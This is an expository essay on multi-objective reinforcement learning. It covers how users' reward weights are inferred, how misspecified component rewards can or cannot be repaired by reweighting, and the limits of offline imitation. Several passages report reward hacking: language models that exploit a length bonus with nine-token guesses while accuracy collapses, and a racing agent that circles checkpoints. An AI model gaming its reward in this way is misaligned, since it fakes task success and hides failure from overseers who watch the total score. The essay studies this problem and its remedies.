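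People's answers can also depend on something the components don't measure. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives an example from a test with five volunteers, most of whom preferred the trajectory segment with the lower recorded return because the other one looked clumsy. If the clumsy segment was also faster, a program that uses only speed and energy to estimate the weights would assign speed a low weight, as if these people cared little about it.

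Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, compared several ways of inferring weights for a simulated household robot that searches for objects. The robot's reward has five components, including speed, exploration and safety. They collected input from people for scenarios such as a search at night while a child sleeps, and measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights set by experts. Other participants then saw two trajectories produced for different scenarios and chose the one that suited a given scenario, so guessing would be right half the time.

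| Input | Amount | Similarity to experts' weights | Correct trajectory chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Comparisons of single trajectories | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Written instruction, read by ChatGPT | 1 | 0.61 | 60% |

Groups work better because all the trajectories in a group share the same weights, which makes the difference between groups easier to see. The similarities are less impressive than they look, because if an expert splits the weight equally between two of the five components, a program that always gives all five equal weight scores 0.63. The best method led to the right trajectory only 65% of the time, but the language model dates from 2023, and a current one might well do better.

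Newer studies try to learn more from each question. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee while keeping the mug upright and close to the table, and staying away from a laptop and a person. For each task, the robot had learned one of these four features poorly, and participants answered ten comparison questions. Choosing questions that targeted the poorly learned feature made the learned reward significantly more accurate, and so did telling participants which feature it was. Doing both helped more than expected from the two separate gains.

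Directing attention to one feature has drawbacks, however. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others, and another preferred to balance the features personally. In simulations with one poorly learned feature, accuracy rose over the first few answers and then fell, because answers about that feature alone give no information about its weight relative to the others, which a weight vector must specify.

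Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot should do, then measured how well the participants' answers recovered a reward the researchers had fixed beforehand. *CRED* (2026), in which people answered six comparisons per task, also scores the result against weights the researchers assigned. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it doesn't show whether people have stable weights of their own.

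### Inferring weights from demonstrations

A program can also infer weights from a demonstration by finding those that make the demonstrated actions most probable under the trained model. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, did this for MORvS(P) and a diffusion policy on D4MORL. Using 128 steps from two logged trajectories, they recovered weights close to the true labels, and the resulting policies did about as well as models given the labels directly. Because the demonstrations came from trained policies and the labels are return shares, the experiment shows that a program can recognise a known style of behaviour, but not that it can recover a person's priorities.

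People do not always give consistent demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier study by Merker's team, participants who had to concentrate on one neglected feature became less careful about the others. A program could interpret that lapse as a low weight on the other features. Participants also found guiding a robot arm by hand more physically demanding than answering comparisons, rating the demand at 32 out of 100 versus 4.

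An error in a safety weight can be dangerous, so Lin and colleagues set it higher than their estimate. Their program estimates an average and a standard deviation for each weight, and on safety tasks it adds about half a standard deviation to the safety weight. An estimate of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10 becomes 0.65, or 0.62 after rescaling so that the weights sum to one. More demonstrations reduce the standard deviation, so less is added. The diffusion policy mostly stayed within the cost limits. The MORvS(P) version did poorly on these tasks, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its need for accurate return targets.

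### Who may change the weights

The weights can affect people who didn't choose them. For example, a passenger in a hurry gains from a higher weight on speed, but a cyclist shares the risk. When the weights balance different people's wishes, as in *LEMUR*, whoever picks the policy also decides whose wishes count for more.

Software may set the weights too. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network adjusts them while a four-legged robot walks, with a penalty on abrupt changes. The output formula keeps every weight above zero but allows weights to become negligible. Whoever trains the second network decides how the robot's priorities shift, and an operator may never see the weights.

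Many interfaces would let a user switch safety off. Hwang and colleagues suggest the weights (1, 0, 0) on speed, exploration and safety for a user in a hurry. Li and colleagues recommend a weight of zero for any component that is unknown or irrelevant to the user, but warn that this flexibility could be misused. With a weight of zero on safety, a policy that maximises the weighted return will trade any amount of safety for the slightest gain in speed. A model that imitates its log is limited to the behaviour recorded there, which helps if every logged driver was careful. But a log collected to cover the full range of trade-offs will include reckless driving, which a user requests by setting the safety weight to zero.

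A designer could set a minimum for the safety weight and let users adjust only the rest. With a minimum of 0.3 and the other 0.7 on speed, the policy still gives up one unit of safety for any speed gain above 0.43 units. The minimum changes how much extra speed is needed to offset a loss of safety, but it doesn't cap the loss, and changing the units of either reward would shift that threshold. If some level of risk is unacceptable at any speed, the system needs a separate limit on risk that users can't edit. Because a sequence model may exceed a limit given as an input, something outside the model has to enforce it, such as a controller that brakes whenever the car gets too close to a cyclist.

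## Errors in the component rewards and what changing the weights can repair

A user can choose sensible weights and still get bad behaviour, because the recorded rewards may themselves be wrong. Take a car whose log has one reward for speed and one for energy saving. At least five kinds of error are possible:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong trade-off | The designer counts speed twice as heavily as the passenger would |
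| Missing component | Nothing records how comfortable the ride is |
| Wrong measure | The energy reward tracks how hard the driver presses the pedal, not the fuel burnt |
| Shared term | Both rewards include the same penalty for braking |
| Noisy measurement | The fuel sensor reads too high on some trips and too low on others |

New weights can fully repair a wrong trade-off. They repair the other errors only in special cases, if at all.

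*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty rewards in a similar way. Some weight the right quantities wrongly, some use the wrong quantity to stand for a concept, and some measure the right quantity in too few places, such as measuring traffic speed only near a merge. The paper evaluates agents trained on nine faulty rewards by the true reward they earn. Five of the nine led to policies with a low true reward, and in four cases behaviour shifted suddenly as the models became more capable.

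### When new weights can repair an error

A little algebra shows which errors the weights can reach. Let f be a list of features of a trajectory, such as its total speed, energy saving and comfort. Suppose the user's true goal is a weighted sum of these features, u · f. (Goals that no weighted sum can express are a separate problem, covered earlier.) Each component reward is also a combination of features, so the vector return is R = M f, where the matrix M has one row per component and one column per feature. The weighted return is then

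w · R = w · (M f) = (Mᵀw) · f

A user who sets the weights w is therefore asking for the goal Mᵀw. The weights repair the error exactly if some permitted w gives

Mᵀw = c × u, for some positive number c

The factor c makes no difference because it only rescales the whole reward. The true goal must be a mixture of the rows of M with no negative weights.

If the car's log records speed and energy saving but not comfort, the rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the weights (0.5, 0.5) give the goal (0.5, 0.5, 0). A passenger whose true goal is (0.8, 0.2, 0) can set the weights to (0.8, 0.2). But no weights can produce the goal of a passenger who wants (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because the comfort entry is always zero.

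This condition guarantees that the two goals rank all behaviour alike. A goal that fails it may still pick out the right policy when there are few to choose from. Skalse and colleagues worked out the theory in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the available policies include all the small variations on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them values all policies equally. If the set of policies is finite, then under a mild condition, every reward is unhackable with respect to at least one other reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently.

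A model tested at 501 weight vectors yields at most 501 policies, so a slightly wrong reward might well rank them correctly. But the theorem proves only that such a reward exists, which is no reason to think the designer's reward is one.

### Correcting a wrong trade-off

If everything the user cares about has its own component, changing the weights can always correct a wrong trade-off in the reward. This ability to correct trade-offs is the best-supported argument for weight-conditioned models. On D4MORL, a single trained model reproduces most of the range of trade-offs in its data, and the user can move between them without retraining. The log must still contain the behaviour that earns a high reward under the corrected weights.

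In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) show that a trade-off can be badly wrong. They reviewed 19 publications on training driving policies by reinforcement learning and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to the car that crashes.

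They also estimated roughly how often a car could crash before each of the nine reward functions scored driving below staying parked. By these estimates, none required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was written for a racing game.

Could runtime weights fix this? Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 1 for progress if the car arrives and 0.5 if it crashes halfway, and a separate component records −1 for a crash. A parked car earns nothing on either. With weight w on progress, the halfway crash beats staying parked whenever w is above two thirds. Knox and colleagues' calculation gives the distance between collisions at which driving is only just worthwhile:

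(1 − w) / w × 10 km

At equal weights, driving is worthwhile even with a collision every 10 kilometres. A user who wants at least a million kilometres between collisions has to set the progress weight to about 0.00001. On a slider with steps of 0.002, like the weights in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the smallest weight above zero corresponds to 4,990 kilometres between collisions. The next step down is zero, where progress earns no reward and the car has no reason to drive.

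The right weights exist, but no user would find them on that slider. If the designer records each crash as −100,000 instead of −1, equal weights correspond to a million kilometres and the slider becomes usable. So even for the error that weights repair best, the repair depends partly on how the designer scaled the components before training.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their rewards by trial and error, adjusting the weights or the terms until the trained car behaved acceptably. Runtime weights make this search take much less computation, since each attempt no longer needs a new training run. However, a reward tuned in one setting may still fail in untested ones, which is another problem Knox and colleagues raise. They discuss multi-objective learning as an alternative, for example to follow changes in the price of fuel, but note that most of their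 checks still apply to whatever weights someone chooses.

### Components that share a term

The D4MORL robot called MO-Ant appears to let a user trade movement along the x axis against movement along the y axis. The appendix of Zhu and colleagues' paper gives the reward at each step:

x reward = x speed + 1 − action cost

y reward = y speed + 1 − action cost

The 1 is a bonus for surviving, and the action cost is half the sum of the squared actions. With weight w on the x reward and 1 − w on the y reward, the weighted reward is

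w × x speed + (1 − w) × y speed + 1 − action cost

The weights sum to one, so they drop out of the last two terms. In matrix form, with survival and action cost as the third and fourth features, the rows are (1, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), so every weight vector gives the goal (w, 1 − w, 1, −1). A user who wants action cost to count double needs something like (0.5, 0.5, 1, −2), which no weight vector can produce.

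The shared terms also affect speed. With all the weight on x, the robot earns a reward of 1 for each unit of speed along the x axis. At equal weights, the best heading is diagonal, and each unit of speed in that direction earns only 0.71, while the effort penalty is unchanged. A user who meant only to turn the robot by 45 degrees has also cut the reward for speed by 29%, so a policy that maximises the weighted return may slow down.

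MO-Hopper has the same structure, but its formula multiplies the squared actions by 0.0002, so effort hardly matters at any setting. The version with three components, MO-Hopper-3obj, takes the action cost out of the running and jumping rewards and puts it in an energy reward of its own:

energy reward = 4 − action cost + 1

The coefficient on action cost is now −w₃, where w₃ is the weight on energy saving, so the user can set it anywhere from 0 to −1. The survival bonus is still in all three components and keeps its coefficient of one.

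However, the constant 4 also acts as a survival bonus, because the hopper stops earning it when a fall ends the run. Each step the hopper stays up earns 1 + 4w₃, before counting running, jumping or effort. Raising the energy weight w₃ from 0 to 0.5 triples this reward, from 1 to 3. A user who wants only to save energy therefore also rewards caution. This is probably harmless for a hopper, but it isn't clear from the name "energy saving".

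Knox and colleagues describe a more worrying overlap in driving, where one component penalises collisions, another penalises repair costs, and both include damage to the car itself. If the features are harm to others, damage to the car, and ordinary wear, and each counts one unit where it appears, the collision component is (1, 1, 0) and the repair component is (0, 1, 1). With weights w and 1 − w, the combined penalty is (w, 1, 1 − w). Damage to the car therefore counts in full at every setting, and harm to others can match it but never exceed it. They recommend splitting such components so that each outcome appears in only one.

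For MO-Ant, a program can easily compute the action cost from the logged actions, add it back to both rewards and record it as a third component. Training an imitating model to use a weight on this component is harder. The policies behind the expert data all learned with the same coefficient on effort, so the log may contain few runs in which the policy consistently uses little force. The force varies more in the amateur data, but it changes at random from step to step.

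### Components that measure the wrong thing

D4MORL's energy-saving rewards fall as the squared actions rise, and squared actions roughly measure how hard the motors push. The power a motor uses also depends on how fast the joint turns, so two gaits with the same energy reward could drain a battery at different rates. Raising the weight on that reward wouldn't favor the gait that uses less power.

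Knox and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to write a reward for progress towards a destination. With the obvious choice, the share of the route covered, a service that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. The researchers would much prefer the second service for their own commutes, but no weight on progress can express this preference because the average reward is the same for both.

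Another common mistake is to reward a style of driving instead of its results. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty on lane changes discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. If lane changes have their own component, the user can remove the penalty by setting that component's weight to zero. But if the designer has folded the penalty into a general "safety" reward, the user can't remove it without also removing the penalty for collisions.

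#### Length of stay in intensive care

In the intensive-care study, Bansal and Sharma use one reward for mortality and one for length of stay. They give no formula for the length-of-stay reward, so the paper leaves open whether an early death would score well on it. The question matters because the most natural formula has exactly this fault. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the number of days divided by 20:

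| Outcome | Survival reward | Length-of-stay reward |
|---|---|---|
| Patient dies on day 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Patient recovers and leaves on day 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a survival weight below about 0.29, the death has the higher weighted return. If no stay lasts longer than 20 days, a survival weight above one half ensures that no death has a higher return than a survival. A hospital could therefore set a minimum weight, which would need to be higher if stays could last longer. But at every survival weight below 1, the formula would still rank a death on day 2 above a death on day 15. Fixing this requires a new formula, such as one that rewards a short stay only if the patient leaves alive.

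Bansal and Sharma test survival weights down to zero, where only length of stay counts. If they used a formula like the one above, a high score at zero weight could come from quick recoveries or quick deaths. Readers could check whether this problem arises if Bansal and Sharma published the formula.

### Missing components

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a simple model to study what happens to things that no reward component records. A person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the reward covers only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resources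 to raise an attribute that the reward covers.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, all equally. The limit is that the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

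| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End, equal weights | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| End, weights (0.8, 0.2) | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 12.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement started so low, then does harm. Every setting ends below the starting total of 16, though equal weights do the least damage.

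In this example the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. The second condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the one before. The proof also assumes an optimiser that eventually maximises the recorded reward, which an imitating model does not do.

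They suggest two remedies. The optimiser could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so any gain in the reward is a real gain, but it's hard to protect many attributes that nobody has specified. Or the person could keep updating the reward, each time choosing the attributes where a gain is currently worth most for the resources it takes. This guarantees progress if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

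Adjusting the weights at runtime is weaker than the second remedy, though it resembles it. In the table, a person who noticed diversity falling below 5 would want to add diversity to the reward, but a user with a slider for revenue and engagement can only move weight between those two.

Adding the missing component is a better repair, and it takes fairly little work with TORA. But somebody has to notice the omission first, and the log has to contain enough information to compute the new reward.

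Sometimes people can recognise bad behaviour without knowing which quantity is missing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, handle this case by learning a correction g and adding it to the original reward:

repaired reward = original reward + g

Their program trains a policy on the current reward, runs it alongside a reference policy, and fits g to judgments of which trajectories are better. Where the original reward ranked a pair correctly, a penalty keeps g close to zero. Where it ranked the pair wrongly, the program favors lowering the worse trajectory's score over raising the better one's. This suits rewards that score bad behavior too highly, such as one that gives a racing agent points for passing checkpoints and so teaches it to circle them forever.

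On a set of benchmarks known for reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A program supplied the comparisons, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes. In matrix terms, g can add a direction that no mixture of the existing rows can produce. Each round needs new trajectories and more training, so the method can't make repairs at runtime. An offline version could perhaps compute g for every logged step and record it as another component, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't try this.

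### Does the method only move the problem?

A sceptic might argue that weight-conditioned models don't reduce misspecification at all. A reward built as a weighted sum can have errors in its weights or in its terms. Setting the weights at runtime makes the user responsible for them, and the user may choose badly. The designer still writes the terms before training, using the same sensors and guesses, so any errors in the terms remain.

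Letting users set the weights doesn't fix errors in the component rewards. A missing comfort reward or a bad length-of-stay formula is just as harmful with a slider as without one. But a user who sees the wrong trade-off between components can correct it in seconds by changing the weights. When a designer's choice of weights is built into a single reward, the same mistake lasts until somebody retrains the model.

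Another argument for separate components is that they are easier to inspect. The TORA paper cites a 2016 recommendation by Amodei and colleagues to combine several reward signals for safety instead of optimising a single aggregate. Some experiments support inspection, but they used language models trained by trial and error.

#### When an easy component takes over

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and an extra reward. In one experiment the extra reward went to any response shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). In another it went to any negative answer, imitating a flaw in a grading program, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct, for models with 1.7 billion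 and 4 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Short, 1.7B | Short, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 on correctness, 0.1 on extra | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Extra reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and the reward for short responses, both models ended up giving bare guesses of about nine tokens. Correctness collapsed while the combined reward kept rising, so anyone watching only the total would have thought training was going well. Plotting the two rewards separately showed the failure at once, which is a real advantage of separate components. But this worked because correctness was one of the recorded rewards, and if only length and formatting had been recorded, no curve would have fallen.

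Other sources describe the same pattern. *COPO* (2025) notes that a model with rewards for format and correctness quickly learns the format and neglects its reasoning. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma replaces a linear reward with one that depends on correctness.

Changing the weights was an unreliable defence. A weight of 0.1 on negative answers barely harmed the larger model but ruined the smaller one. This is partly because the training method samples a group of answers to each question and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If no answer to a hard question is correct, only the extra reward differs between answers, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. A bonus of 0.1 then has the same effect as a bonus of 0.5. An offline sequence model does not rescale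 rewards this way, so it won't necessarily fail for the same reason.

The remedy in the last row of the table gives a reward of 0 for a wrong answer of any length, 0.5 for a correct long answer and 1 for a correct short one. A weighted sum of correctness and shortness can't produce these rewards, because it adds the same amount for shortness whether the answer is right or wrong. To get the same effect in an offline model, the designer has to record "correct and short" as a separate feature, just as a hospital would have to record "left early and alive".

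Inspection also requires researchers to publish the details. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. More recently, Bansal and Sharma did not publish their formula.

### How far imitation limits the damage

The language models in these experiments could discover nine-token guesses because they learned from their own attempts. A model that imitates a log can't easily find a trick that nobody in the log used, so wrong rewards might be less dangerous for it.

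Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the best evidence that offline training can produce good policies from wrong rewards. They trained offline methods on a simulated hopper after replacing its rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The resulting policies often ran better and stayed upright longer than the policy that had produced the data. The effect appeared on dozens of datasets and with several methods, including the decision transformer.

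Their explanation is that offline methods avoid situations the log doesn't cover, and many logs mostly cover sensible behaviour. For instance, a robot's log often stops when the robot falls, so a policy that keeps to familiar states also keeps the robot upright. They prove that a sufficiently cautious offline method does well if either the rewards are right or the data is biased in the user's favour.

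This protection is weaker for a model with adjustable weights. The weights have an effect only if the log covers a wide range of behaviour, but Li, Misra and colleagues warn that wider coverage can make offline learning more sensitive to wrong rewards. If a model behaves well whatever rewards it trains on, the rewards have little influence on it, so a user who changes the rewards' weights will see little change. Bias in the data can also work against the user, so that even the right reward may lead to the wrong behaviour.

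They suggest routinely training on wrong rewards to check how much of a good result comes from the data. A similar check for weight-conditioned models would be to shuffle one component's rewards between trajectories, retrain, and see whether the weight on that component still seems to work.

#### Choosing runs by a mismeasured score

Asking for a high recorded reward selects runs whose reward is overstated, and imitation does not prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of what people want and a spurious feature, and shows that selecting on the mixture also selects for the spurious feature. In one of its examples, training on a reward that looked accurate makes the results less acceptable.

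A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true values of the logged runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sensor adds an independent error with the same distribution, and the log records the sum. The expected true value of a run with a given recorded score is

score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

A run with a recorded score of 2 has an expected true value of 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1. If a user sets the return target to 2, the model imitates runs that are worth 1 on average. With 50,000 runs, the highest recorded score would be around 6, and the expected true value of that run would be about 3.

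So the user gets half of what they would expect from the log, even though every imitated run really happened. A higher target still leads to better behaviour in this example, but it may not when there are occasional large errors. If the energy sensor fails on one run in a thousand and records 10 whatever the robot does, a target of 10 makes the model imitate those runs, which are no better than average.

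Changing the weights can compensate a little for noise. Suppose a user values speed and energy saving equally, and the log records speed exactly but energy saving with the error just described. The best guess at a run's total value is then its speed score plus half its energy score, so the best weights for choosing runs are (2/3, 1/3) instead of (1/2, 1/2). This raises the correlation between the weighted score and the true total modestly, from 0.82 to 0.87. Choosing these weights requires knowing how noisy the sensor is. The D4MORL simulator computes its rewards exactly, so results on that benchmark can't be used to judge how much this matters in practice.

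Systematic error in a component reward is harder to detect than random error. If the error is random, a user who asks for a score of 2 will see new runs with an average recorded score of 1. This is the same shortfall that luck produces, and it shows the user that something is wrong. But suppose the fuel sensor always reads low when the driver brakes sharply. The model then learns to brake sharply, the sensor reads low again, and the recorded score matches the requested 2. Neither more runs nor different return targets would reveal the error, and lowering the weight on fuel would only give less priority to saving fuel. Detecting the error requires comparing the sensor's readings with the fuel measured at the pump.
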